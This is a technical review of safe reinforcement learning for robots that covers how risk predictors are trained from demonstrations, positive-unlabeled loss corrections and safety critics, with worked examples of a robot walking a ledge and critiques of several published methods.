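# Learning Safety Risk Predictors from Demonstrations and Updating Them Online under Distribution Shift

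## What a risk predictor estimates and why it is trained before the agent acts

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's control program, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. On a physical robot, some errors are falls, collisions or broken objects. Safe reinforcement learning studies how to reduce the number of such accidents, including during training. One common tool is a *risk predictor*, a learned function that estimates the chance that a state, an action or a sequence of actions leads to an accident. If the estimate for an action is too high, the agent takes a different action.

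A learned function needs examples, though, and *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) states that "learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states". An agent that starts without a predictor has to get those examples by having accidents itself. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, someone has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton before the robot can gather more experience. But a robot that never risks tipping anything over doesn't learn the task.

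Developers usually gather examples, including accidents, from a simulator, a slow-moving robot supervised by a person, or old accident records, and train the predictor on them before letting the agent act. Accidents still happen, but they are fewer and do less damage. However, the examples come from one environment and one way of behaving, and the agent will soon act differently in a different environment.

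### The constrained decision process

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. In the version that most work on risk predictors uses, it has these parts:

- a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less;
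- a cost $C(s)$, which is 1 if the state is a constraint violation (a fall, a collision) and 0 otherwise.

The episode ends at the first violation. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose risk stays at or below a threshold $\varepsilon$.

Thananjeyan and colleagues chose a yes-or-no cost because it is easier to supply than a graded one. Anyone can tell that a robot has fallen over, but scoring how close it came to falling is much harder. Because an episode ends at a violation, it can contain at most one, so its costs add up to either 0 or 1. The average of such a total is the probability that it is 1, so the probability of a violation is an expected sum of costs. Existing reinforcement learning methods for predicting sums of rewards can therefore predict violations too.

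Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, worked this out two decades ago. Most earlier writing on risk in the field was concerned with the variability of the total reward or with its worst outcomes. Geibel and Wysotzki meant something closer to ordinary usage. They marked some states as error states, a set $\Phi$, and defined the risk of a state $x$ under a policy $\pi$ as the probability of ever entering one from there:

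$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = P(\exists i: x_i \in \Phi \mid x_0 = x)$$

Their motivating case is a chemical plant that may explode if the pressure passes a limit. With a huge negative reward for explosions, a good policy would generally avoid them, but nobody could tell from the total reward how likely an explosion was, or require that the chance stay below one in a thousand. They also thought it inappropriate to combine human lives and the plant's yield in a single sum.

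Geibel and Wysotzki note that if risk and reward share a discount factor, then for any fixed weighting of the two, a suitable negative reward would produce the same best policies as a separate risk function. The separate function adds a risk estimate that can be compared with a threshold. In their grid world, where the agent slips in a wrong direction with probability 0.21, minimising risk reduced the average value only slightly, from 0.46 for the policy that ignored risk to 0.442. The agent learned its risk estimates by entering error states itself, which does no harm in a grid world. Later researchers turned to demonstrations to avoid learning this way.

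### Three quantities called risk

Papers use the word "risk" for at least three different numbers, and an example shows how much they differ. A robot has to walk ten steps along a ledge. At each step, it slips off with probability 0.02 if the ledge is dry and 0.10 if it is wet. Slips at different steps are independent, and a fall counts as the constraint violation.

*Next-step risk* is the probability that the next state is a violation, $P(C(s_{t+1})=1 \mid s_t,a_t)$. On the ledge, it is the slip probability.

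*H-step risk* is the probability of a violation within the next $H$ steps if the agent keeps following its policy. The robot avoids a violation for ten dry steps with probability $0.98^{10}$, so its risk is $1-0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$. On the wet ledge, its risk is $1-0.90^{10} \approx 0.65$.

*Discounted risk* has no fixed horizon. It counts a violation $k$ steps away at a reduced weight $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$:

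$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{k}\, C(s_{t+k})\right]$$

With $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=1$, this is the probability of ever having an accident, which is how Geibel and Wysotzki originally defined risk. With any smaller value, it is at most that probability. At $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.9$, a fall on the tenth step gets about a third of its undiscounted weight.

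| Quantity, at the start of the ten-step walk | Dry | Wet | Effect of a threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step risk | 0.02 | 0.10 | allows both walks |
| H-step risk, $H=10$ | 0.18 | 0.65 | allows dry, forbids wet |
| Discounted risk, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.9$ | 0.11 | 0.42 | allows dry, forbids wet |

Even a perfectly accurate next-step predictor would let the robot walk onto a wet ledge from which it falls two times in three. The H-step risk and the discounted risk lead to the same decisions at a threshold of 0.2, but at 0.15 the H-step risk rules out the dry walk and the discounted risk allows it. A threshold therefore means very little unless the quantity it applies to is also given. An H-step threshold of 0.2 allows a ledge of up to eleven steps when dry and two when wet.

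Srinivasan and colleagues ran a simulation close to this one. They added noise to the agent's movements and gave it two routes to its goal, a narrow bridge between two lava pits and a long detour around them. The agent took the detour when the threshold on discounted risk was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2.

Estimating risk only for the next step can miss delayed failures, which is a practical problem for walking robots. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, point out that a scuffed foot or a poor recovery step may cause no immediate violation and still leave a four-legged robot unable to prevent a fall several steps later. Their network estimates whether the robot will still be upright after $H$ steps. Longer horizons handled these delayed failures better, but they made training harder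 and could make the system over-cautious once conditions changed.

H-step prediction in deep reinforcement learning goes back at least to Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They noticed that deep Q-networks, the standard game-playing agents of the time, kept returning to catastrophes they had already learned to avoid. Once an agent avoids a catastrophe, examples of it drop out of the agent's memory, the network forgets them, and the agent makes the same mistake again. A large negative reward doesn't help, because it drops out along with the examples. They added a separate classifier, the "fear model". After a catastrophe, the last $k_r$ states of the episode went into a danger store and the earlier ones into a safe store. They trained the classifier on batches drawn half from each store, and lowered the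 value the agent assigned to entering a state by the classifier's output times a constant. When $k_r$ was too small, the method seemed not to help, since the classifier predicted danger only in states from which catastrophe was already inevitable.

Training on batches that are half dangerous and half safe examples makes danger look far more common than it is, so the classifier's output is higher than the true frequency of catastrophe. This is tolerable when the output is used as a penalty term, but the output would be too high to compare correctly with a threshold of 0.2.

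A *risk classifier*, such as the fear model, learns from labelled examples whether a violation follows within a fixed number of steps. A *safety critic* learns discounted risk by a Bellman recursion, which computes the estimate for one step from the estimate for the next. The literature uses these terms loosely. Ju and colleagues call their network a safety critic although it learns from $H$-step labels, and *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a hybrid, a discounted sum that stops after $H$ steps.

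H-step risk and discounted risk both depend on what the agent does after the action being assessed. A robot that takes one step out onto the dry ledge and one step back runs a risk of $1-0.98^2 = 0.04$. If it follows the same first step with nine more, the risk is 0.18. Only next-step risk can be assigned to the first step on its own. Srinivasan and colleagues ran into this problem in training. If the examples include a reckless early policy, even a cautious action looks dangerous because reckless actions came after it.

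### What recorded behaviour can teach

A predictor trained in advance can only be as informative as the recordings it is trained on. In his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets*, Thananjeyan (2022) groups much of his work by whether the robot uses earlier successes or earlier failures to guide its exploration.

Safe demonstrations come from a careful person or from an agent that has already learned to behave safely. They show where one can go without harm. In Thananjeyan's success-based methods, the robot keeps a set of states from which it has already completed the task, and explores outside that set only as long as it can probably get back. Safe demonstrations don't show where the danger begins, and they can make the actions in them look safer than they are. About 82 of every 100 walks along the dry ledge end without a fall, and about 35 of every 100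 do even on the wet ledge, so a recording without a fall is weak evidence that the walk was safe. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) therefore treats uneventful examples as unlabeled instead of safe, an approach called positive-unlabeled learning.

A demonstrator can collect examples of violations by causing accidents on purpose. For their navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues started the agent in various places and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot arm must lift one block without toppling its neighbours, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to the controls once it was close. Such data need not include any successful attempts at the task. They cover the boundary of the unsafe region and the last few steps before it, which safe demonstrations leave out. But the demonstrator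 decides how many accidents there are, so the data are a poor guide to how often things go wrong in normal operation. The agent's own accidents may also look nothing like the demonstrated ones. For example, it might clip a wall sideways while heading for its goal instead of running straight into it.

Mixed logs are existing records, such as earlier training runs, other tasks in the same workspace, and records of car accidents. They contain good and bad outcomes in roughly their natural proportions, so they are the best source for estimating frequencies, provided that the conditions resemble those the agent will meet. However, they blend conditions and policies. Suppose that half the logged walks were on dry ledges and half on wet ones, and nobody recorded which. The best possible predictor would then assign every ten-step walk a risk of 0.42, which is right on average but wrong for both dry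 and wet ledges.

Developers can also deliberately combine different kinds of data. Li and colleagues collect three separate datasets for a robot arm: completed tasks, escapes from near-failure, and failures. They train the failure predictor on the completed tasks and failures, and use the escapes to train a second policy that takes over when predicted risk is high.

### How much training beforehand buys

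The most direct evidence comes from Thananjeyan and colleagues, who switched off parts of their system on the block-lifting task. The ratio of successes to violations fell sharply without training on recorded data, and much less without updates during the agent's own learning. They normally supplied 20,000 recorded transitions (single steps of experience), but the system still worked well with 1,000 and declined markedly only below that. Updating may matter more in other settings, because these recordings came from the same simulated environment in which the agent then acted, which left little for the updates to correct. The test also removed advance training from both the predictor and the policy that takes over in danger, so it doesn't show which of them needed it more.

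Zhang and Guo found a steeper dependence on data. When they kept only a tenth of the demonstrations, reward per time step divided by the number of violations fell from 23.54 to 10.06 for a simulated four-legged robot and from 8.86 to 4.94 for a one-legged hopper. The four-legged robot's result varied widely across the five runs, with a spread of about 16 around the 23.54. The same demonstrations also taught the agent its repertoire of movements, so the drop is not due to the risk predictor alone.

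Li and colleagues report 73.1% fewer failures requiring human intervention and an 11.3% gain in task performance across three tasks on a real robot arm. The reduction in failures reflects the predictor and takeover policy together, but it is still evidence that the approach works outside simulators.

### Four stages, and what can shift

A risk predictor goes through four stages. Developers *train* it on recorded data. The agent *uses* it to block, replace or discourage actions. It is *updated* with the agent's new experience, although Li and colleagues leave theirs fixed at this stage. A person or an automatic test *checks* whether its estimates still match what happens.

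Each stage can go wrong when deployment differs from the recordings. A predictor that learned on the dry ledge and has no input for wetness still gives 0.18 after rain. The threshold of 0.2 lets the robot walk, and it falls in 65 walks out of 100: a *missed danger*. If the recordings were wet and the ledge is now dry, the predictor gives 0.65 and blocks a walk that the threshold should have allowed, which is a *false alarm*. Rain is only one of several kinds of distribution shift:

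- The dynamics change, so that the same action has different consequences, as on the wet ledge.
- The states change, and the agent reaches places that the recordings don't cover.
- The policy changes, so that different actions follow the one under assessment.
- The share of dangerous situations changes, for example because the demonstrator staged most of the accidents.

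## Training a risk classifier when demonstrations contain few accidents

A risk classifier normally learns from examples of actions that led to an accident and actions that were safe. Recordings of careful behaviour contain few accidents. They also cannot confirm that an action was safe, because they show only that no accident followed before the recording ended.

### Why an uneventful recording does not prove safety

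Suppose the classifier has to predict whether a robot will fall within ten steps. If a recording ends six steps after the robot starts along a wet ledge, it would miss a fall on the seventh. In a longer recording, a fall on the eleventh step is just outside the ten-step window that begins with the first step, so the first step is not labeled as leading to a fall.

Near misses cause a different kind of error. Zhang and Guo point out that a decision can bring the agent close to a violation without causing one, and the recording then looks like any other success. Skilled demonstrators make this worse because they recover from stumbles that would make a beginner fall. The label "no fall within ten steps" is then correct for the expert but not for the less skilled agent that will use the classifier.

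A classifier can learn the correct risk even when some dangerous walks end safely. Suppose 65 of every 100 walks on a wet surface end in a fall, and a developer labels those unsafe and the other 35 safe. A classifier trained on enough of these walks correctly estimates the risk of a fall as 0.65. The label "safe" is misleading when it is systematically wrong, as it is for recordings that were cut off and for expert recoveries.

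### How Safe Skill Planning labels its data

Zhang and Guo's method, Safe Skill Planning (SSkP), predicts the risk of short sequences of actions instead of single actions. It represents these sequences with three neural networks, a design taken from earlier work by Pertsch, Lee and Lim. An encoder compresses ten consecutive actions into a list of ten numbers, called a *skill*, and a decoder turns a skill back into ten actions. The third network, the skill prior, uses only the current state to propose the sort of skill the demonstrator tended to use there. (The skill prior is unrelated to the class prior discussed below.) When the agent later acts, it compares candidate skills by their predicted risk.

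Each of the classifier's training examples is a pair of a state and a skill. A pair is positive, meaning unsafe, if a violation follows within $H = 10$ steps, and unlabelled otherwise. Because an episode ends at its first violation, each accident yields at most ten positives. An episode of 500 steps that ends in a fall contributes 10 positives and 490 unlabelled pairs, and an episode without a fall contributes no positives.

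Most of the pool is presumably safe, but it also contains the near misses and the decisions whose consequences came too late. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a classifier on such data without labeling each pair as safe or unsafe. It does require the fraction of pairs in the pool that are unsafe, called the class prior, $\lambda$.

### The PU loss

Let $P$ be the predicted probability that a pair is unsafe. SSkP uses the standard log loss, which charges $-\log P$ for an unsafe example and $-\log(1-P)$ for a safe one. Write $L^1(D)$ for the average of the first charge over a dataset $D$, and $L^0(D)$ for the average of the second. With full labels, the quantity to minimise would be

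$$\lambda\, L^1(\text{unsafe}) + (1-\lambda)\, L^0(\text{safe}).$$

The positives $D_p$ supply the unsafe part, but there are no confirmed safe examples for the rest. The unlabelled pool $D_u$ makes up for this. If a share $\lambda$ of the pool is unsafe and the remainder safe, then treating the whole pool as safe costs, on average,

$$L^0(D_u) = \lambda\, L^0(D_p) + (1-\lambda)\, L^0(\text{safe}).$$

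This step assumes that the known positives look like the unsafe pairs hidden in the pool. Moving one term to the other side gives the missing part of the loss:

$$(1-\lambda)\, L^0(\text{safe}) = L^0(D_u) - \lambda\, L^0(D_p).$$

The developer computes the classifier's loss as if every pair in the pool were safe, then subtracts the part of that loss due to the unsafe pairs. Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama worked out this estimate in 2014 and 2015.

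The correction subtracted for unsafe pairs in the pool can become too large. Suppose the prior probability that a pair is unsafe is 0.1, and a classifier predicts 0.02 for every unlabelled pair and 0.95 for every positive. Treating the whole pool as safe gives an average loss of $-\log 0.98 = 0.020$, and the correction is $0.1 \times (-\log 0.05) = 0.300$. The estimated loss on safe examples is then $0.020 - 0.300 = -0.28$, which is impossible because no example can have a negative loss. If a tenth of the pool were unsafe and resembled the positives, the classifier would have predicted values near 0.95 for about a tenth of the pool, and the average loss on the pool would have been at least 0.3. Instead, it has learned to recognise the positives in its training set but not similar pairs elsewhere.

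Unless something prevents it, training pushes the estimate further below zero, because the classifier can keep lowering it by memorising a handful of accidents. Raising the predictions on positives from 0.95 to 0.999 takes the estimate from $-0.28$ to $-0.67$, and there is no lower limit.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, showed this happening on images of handwritten digits, with 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. (The "risk" in their title is the statistician's word for expected loss.) As the training loss of a flexible network kept falling, its loss on new images stopped improving and ended above that of a network trained on ordinary labels. Their remedy was to stop the estimate from going below zero. SSkP adopts it with a slack term $\xi \ge 0$:

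$$L_{\text{PU}} = \lambda\, L^1(D_p) + \max\big(-\xi,\; L^0(D_u) - \lambda\, L^0(D_p)\big).$$

A positive $\xi$ allows slightly negative values, which can arise by chance in a small batch of data. Zhang and Guo set $\xi$ to 0 in their experiments. In the example above, the correction replaces $-0.28$ with 0, so the total loss is 0.005, the classifier's loss on the positives.

Once the maximum clips the term, the term no longer affects training, and the rest of the loss only pushes predictions on positives higher. Kiryo and colleagues instead adjusted the network in the opposite direction whenever the term fell below the tolerance on a batch, to undo some of the overfitting. This procedure gave the lowest loss on new digits of all the methods they compared.

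SSkP seems to need such protection. Its classifier is a small network, but pre-training runs for 20,000 steps with 256 examples each, which amounts to about 5 million examples drawn from only 100,000 recorded transitions.

### What the output means

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, one can work out what a PU classifier learns. Let $f(x)$ be the share of occurrences of a pair $x$ that an accident followed in the recordings, and $\ell$ the share of all recorded pairs that are positive. If the pool is the complete set of recordings, the loss is lowest at

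$$P(x) = \frac{\lambda}{\ell}\, f(x),$$

as long as the result stays below 1. An ordinary classifier, trained with every uneventful pair labelled as safe, would learn $f(x)$. PU learning multiplies this by a constant.

If 1% of the recorded pairs are positive and the developer sets the prior to 10%, each prediction is ten times the recorded accident frequency, so a skill that led to a fall 2% of the time gets a predicted risk of 0.2. This may be a sensible correction for a skilled demonstrator's recoveries, but it also shifts every prediction relative to the risk threshold, by an amount that depends entirely on the prior.

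Because the multiplication preserves the order of the predictions, the ordinary and PU classifiers rank skills by risk in the same way. SSkP's agent selects skills by comparing them with each other, so any benefit from PU learning must come from how the network generalises from limited data. For instance, PU learning might make the network less likely to memorise each near miss as safe. Zhang and Guo tested SSkP without the risk predictor and with a simpler method of choosing skills, but they did not test a version with ordinary labels, so their results don't show that PU learning is what helps.

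### Whether recorded accidents are typical

The constant factor is correct only if every unsafe decision is equally likely to lead to a recorded accident. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual assumption, in which each positive example is labeled with a constant probability $c$.

Recorded accidents are rarely a random sample of the unsafe pairs, because some unsafe pairs lead to accidents more often than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recorded pairs are unsafe, 50 of them severe and 50 mild. The robot falls after 90% of the severe pairs but only 10% of the mild ones, where the demonstrator usually recovers. The recordings then contain about 45 severe accidents and 5 mild ones. With the correct prior of 0.1, the classifier gives the mild pairs a risk of $(0.1/0.05) \times 0.1 = 0.2$.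 That is far too low as the probability that they are unsafe, which is 1 by assumption, and twice the rate at which the robot actually fell. For the severe pairs the formula gives 1.8, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the loss drives those predictions towards 1.

A negative loss estimate is usually caused by overfitting, but here it would occur even with unlimited data, because severe accidents are much more common among the positives than among unsafe pairs in general. The correction would then hide evidence that an assumption had failed.

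The derivation also assumes that the pool is a sample of all pairs, including the positives, but SSkP's pool holds only the pairs that remain after the positives are moved to their own set. If 50 of the 100 unsafe pairs end in a recorded accident, the pool has 950 pairs, 50 of them unsafe, so its unsafe share is 5.3% instead of 10%. Wang and colleagues call this *internal label shift* and give the general formula for the pool's unsafe share, $(1-c)\lambda/(1-c\lambda)$.

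In two tests on standard image collections, Kiryo and colleagues' method classified 82.0% and 74.3% of images correctly when the pool lacked the labelled positives. Adding the positives back whenever the training procedure computed the loss on the pool raised these figures to 85.5% and 77.7%. Without this change, the accuracy of such methods fell as the number of labelled positives grew, although more labels ought to help.

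Neither group tested risk prediction, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of when the problem would matter. If only 10 of the 100 unsafe pairs lead to a recorded accident, 9.1% of the remaining pool is unsafe, which is close enough to 10%. The mismatch is small when demonstrations contain very few accidents and grows as the agent adds its own accidents to the data. The correction takes one line of code, so there is little reason to leave it out.

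### Where the class prior comes from

Zhang and Guo cite two methods for estimating the prior $\lambda$ from positive and unlabelled data. Their list of settings includes the horizon, the slack and the network sizes, but not the value of $\lambda$. This is a serious omission because $\lambda$ sets the scale of every prediction.

The prior is difficult to estimate even in principle. The recordings only put an upper limit on it, since the formula above must not give any pair a risk greater than 1, and every smaller value fits the data equally well. In the ledge example, suppose the log of half dry and half wet walks also records wetness. With a prior of 0.42, the share of walks that end in a fall, both predictions are correct. An estimator that chose the largest prior the data allow would choose 0.64. The predictions would rise from 0.18 to 0.28 for a dry walk and from 0.65 to 1.0 for a wet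 one, and a threshold of 0.2 would now block the dry walk, a false alarm. A prior that is too low makes the predictions too low, which leads to missed dangers.

Kiryo and colleagues tested their method with priors between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true value. On handwritten digits, any error in the prior made the results worse, and underestimates hurt more than overestimates. On one collection of photographs, the best result came from a prior 20% too high. They suggest that a larger prior triggers the correction more often and so counteracts overfitting. This is mildly reassuring for safety, where one would also prefer to overestimate. However, the true priors in these tests were between 0.4 and 0.5. When accidents make up about 1% of the data, an estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

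A developer also cannot detect the error by measuring accuracy on a separate labelled set, because that set would need confirmed safe cases. Wang and colleagues found that many published PU methods had been tuned using such cases anyway. They examined two substitutes that use only positives and unlabelled data. The first estimates accuracy but requires the class prior, so an error in the prior also distorts the estimate. The second measures how often a known positive receives a higher score than an unlabelled example. It doesn't require the prior, but it only evaluates how the classifier ranks examples, so a classifier whose risks are all ten times too high can still score well.

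### Labels for skills that nobody performed

The most questionable step in SSkP is how it forms training pairs. Zhang and Guo take each state from the recording but pair it with a skill from the skill prior network instead of the skill the demonstrator used. The label still depends on what happened after the demonstrator's own actions.

The prior network supplies the skill for every pair because the encoder needs ten actions to produce one, and fewer than ten remain near the end of an episode. All positive pairs lie within ten steps of a violation, so at most one per accident has a full sequence. Had the encoder been used for pairs with full sequences and the prior network for the rest, the classifier could have learned to tell the two networks' outputs apart instead of learning to recognize danger.

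But the solution can label the wrong action as unsafe. Suppose the demonstrator takes a long stride on the ledge and falls, while the prior network proposes a short shuffle for the same state. The training set now contains the shuffle, marked as unsafe. In another recording from the same spot, the demonstrator shuffles safely while the network proposes a stride, and the stride enters the unlabelled pool.

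This problem is systematic because the network proposes a skill from the state alone, without regard to what the demonstrator did next. Within any state, the proposed skill is therefore unrelated to the label. Even with unlimited data of this kind, a classifier would learn which states tend to precede accidents and make no use of the skill. But the agent needs the classifier to compare skills within a single state.

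SSkP corrects some of this once the agent starts to act, because it then also collects pairs with the skill the agent actually executed, about one in every ten. The version of SSkP without a risk predictor performed clearly worse, so the predictor contributes something. But that version lacked the predictor both before and during the agent's own learning, so the comparison can't show how much the predictor learned about individual skills from the demonstrations.

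### How much data the classifier needs

Training on a tenth of the demonstrations roughly halved SSkP's score, and Zhang and Guo also tested amounts between a tenth and the full set. The score is reward per time step divided by violations, multiplied by 1,000, so halving both reward and violations leaves it unchanged. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs.

| Share of demonstrations | Transitions | Four-legged robot (Ant) | One-legged robot (Hopper) |
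|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 23.54 ± 15.96 | 8.86 ± 1.93 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 19.30 ± 9.33 | 7.96 ± 1.23 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 15.09 ± 10.56 | 6.17 ± 1.15 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10.06 ± 6.79 | 4.94 ± 0.88 |

Scores in both columns decline gradually as the amount of data falls, with no point at which more data stops helping. The Hopper results are more reliable, because the differences between neighbouring rows for Ant are well within the spread. With 10% of the data, SSkP scored lower on Hopper than SMBPO, which learns without demonstrations and scored 5.74. A small set of demonstrations may therefore be worse than none, at least when combined with the rest of SSkP.

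Producing the demonstrations also required training an SMBPO agent in the same environments for ten million steps, ten times as many as the agent they were supposed to help. That is fine for a controlled experiment, but it means that the SMBPO agent had accidents during that training, and that the experiment tests a shortage of data with no change in the environment.

### Comparing accidents with everything else

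A classifier can also avoid the subtraction that makes the PU loss go negative. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, trained one to distinguish state-action pairs on the way to an accident from pairs drawn at random from all of the agent's experience. The random pairs may include dangerous ones, so nobody has to certify them as safe. With $y=1$ for "leads to an unsafe state", the ideal output of this classifier is

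$$F(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a \mid y=1)\,p(y=1)}{p(s,a \mid y=1)\,p(y=1) + p(s,a)}.$$

By Bayes' theorem, the risk is then $F/(1-F)$. On the wet ledge, $F$ would be $0.65/1.65 \approx 0.39$, which converts back to a risk of 0.65. Since a risk can't exceed 1, Zhang and Guo restrict $F$ to at most 0.5.

PU learning estimates this same quantity from a complete pool, but the loss used here cannot become negative. The method still requires the class prior, $p(y=1)$, and the paper gives no procedure for finding it. If a developer just drew equal numbers of accident pairs and random pairs, the effect would be the same as setting the prior to 1, and the estimated risk of a dry walk on the ledge would be 0.44 instead of 0.18.

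The paper also defines positives inconsistently. The main text counts every pair from a trajectory that leads to an unsafe state, but the algorithm adds only the last pair before the violation to the set of unsafe examples. If a robot falls on its tenth step, the first definition gives ten positives and the second gives one. Training on all ten would teach the classifier the risk of falling over the whole walk, while training on only the last would teach it the risk of falling on the next step. On the ledge, these risks differ by a factor of between six and nine.

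The 2022 method uses no demonstrations, so the agent collects its unsafe examples by having accidents. On two of four simulated robots, the method needed more unsafe examples than SMBPO did before it performed well. SSkP's pre-training was meant to reduce the number needed.

### Labelling every action

PU learning is unnecessary when every example has a reliable label. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow et al., 2022) assumes a dataset in which every state-action pair is labeled for whether it violated a safety constraint. In its experiments, a robot arm had to lift objects out of containers without touching the sides, as in the board game Operation. The simulator detects contact, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

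SAFER is trained to make safe actions more likely and unsafe ones less likely, and it does not produce a separate risk estimate. It also infers a "safety variable" from the last few camera images, to capture information such as the position of an obstacle that is now out of view. Slack and colleagues argue against leaving unsafe examples out of the training data, because generative models are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs and may assign a high probability to unsafe actions that were missing from training.

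In six of the harder tasks, agents using SAFER committed about 2,800 violations in total over 50,000 steps per task, while agents using PARROT, a similar method that learns only from good examples, committed about 10,500. A single task accounted for three-quarters of that gap (610 violations with SAFER against 6,332 with PARROT), and in another the two were practically equal (10 against 13). SAFER also had the higher success rate in all six. The results support using unsafe examples, although SAFER's safety variable also contributed. When Slack and colleagues removed it in two tasks, success never rose above 10%.

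Like the uncorrected PU loss, SAFER's objective puts no limit on the reward for making unsafe actions unlikely. This can make training unstable, so Slack and colleagues freeze that part of the objective when it begins to diverge. They also acknowledge that the method may not work where nobody has records of past failures or can simulate them. In their own setting, the labels mark only the moment of contact, so an approach that makes contact inevitable three steps later counts as safe.

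### Labelling whole trajectories

*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) labels whole trajectories, so it doesn't need to identify which step was at fault. The method adds up the safety costs in each recorded trajectory and labels the trajectory unsafe if the total exceeds a limit. The safe trajectories with the highest rewards form a "desirable" set, while those with the lowest rewards join the unsafe trajectories in an "undesirable" set. A classifier then learns to tell the two sets apart.

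The classifier is the policy itself. A trajectory's score depends on how much more likely its actions are under the new policy $\pi$ than under a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that imitates the recordings:

$$\psi(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. Training raises the scores of desirable trajectories and lowers those of undesirable ones, so the policy learns to favor the behavior in the desirable trajectories. Gong and colleagues report high rewards within the safety limit on most of 38 benchmark tasks.

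The method is of little use for estimating risk. A low score can mean that a trajectory was dangerous or merely unproductive, and the score does not give a probability of an accident to which a threshold could be applied. The method also fails to account for danger that did not lead to an accident. If the wet ledge is the quicker route, a robot that crosses it without falling earns a high reward, and the method adds its trajectory to the desirable set with extra weight.

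## Training a safety critic to see further ahead

A classifier with a ten-step horizon needs a record of the ten steps after each example, and it ignores anything that happens later. A safety critic has no fixed horizon and learns from single steps. Training passes risk estimates back from each recorded accident to the action just before it, then to the action before that, and so on.

### The Bellman recursion

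If the current state is a violation, its risk is 1. Otherwise, the risk is the average risk at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor:

$$Q(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $c$ is 1 if $s$ is a violation and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action the policy takes in $s'$. The discount $\gamma$ is the $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ defined earlier. The factor $1-c$ removes the second term after a violation, because the episode is over.

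Srinivasan and colleagues train a neural network with parameters $\psi$ to satisfy this rule as closely as possible, by minimising a squared error:

$$J(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_\psi(s,a) - \big(c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',a')\big)\big)^2\Big]$$

The average is over recorded steps. $Q_\psi(s,a)$ is the network's current estimate, and the expression subtracted from it is the target. The *target network* $\bar{Q}$ is a delayed copy of the same network. If the current network produced the targets, every adjustment to an estimate would immediately move the targets too, which could make training unstable.

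Suppose the network initially outputs 0 for every state, the discount is 0.9, and one recording ends in a fall. Training raises the estimate for the fallen state to 1, then the estimate for the step before it to 0.9, then the estimate for the step before that to 0.81. Eventually the fall raises every estimate in the episode, but by less than 0.1 for states 22 or more steps before it.

### One ledge, several risks

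The estimate for a step depends on the discount and on what the robot does afterwards. On the dry ledge, the robot slips with probability 0.02 at each step. If it walks on forever, its situation after a safe step is the same as before, so $Q = \gamma(0.02 + 0.98\,Q)$, which gives

$$Q = \frac{0.02\,\gamma}{1-0.98\,\gamma}.$$

If it takes one step and then leaves the ledge, it can slip only once, and the risk is $0.02\,\gamma$.

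| Discount $\gamma$ | Walks on forever | Steps off after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.018 |
| 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.020 |

The first step is the same in both columns. With a discount of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.1, the robot may take that step if it will step off afterwards, but not if it will keep walking. Raising the discount to 0.99 more than quadruples the discounted risk of walking on, even though the ledge and the robot are unchanged.

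The risk value also depends on which step the violation is assigned to. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) assign it to the step that leads into the violating state, not to the state itself. This removes one factor of $\gamma$, so with a discount of 0.9, the risk of walking on is 0.17 instead of 0.15.

### Whose actions come next

A developer training a critic on recordings has to choose where the next action $a'$ comes from. The simplest choice is the recorded action, in which case the critic estimates the demonstrator's risk. If the demonstrator always left the ledge after one step, the critic estimates a risk of 0.018 for stepping onto it, but an agent that keeps walking along the ledge faces about eight times that risk.

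The developer can instead take $a'$ from the agent's own policy. The critic then estimates risk under the right policy, but the target includes an estimate for an action that may not appear in the data. If the action is missing, the data can't correct the estimate. Suppose the network outputs 0 for walking on from the second step. The target for the first step is then $0.9 \times (0.02 + 0.98 \times 0) = 0.018$, the same wrong answer as before, and further training passes the error back to earlier steps.

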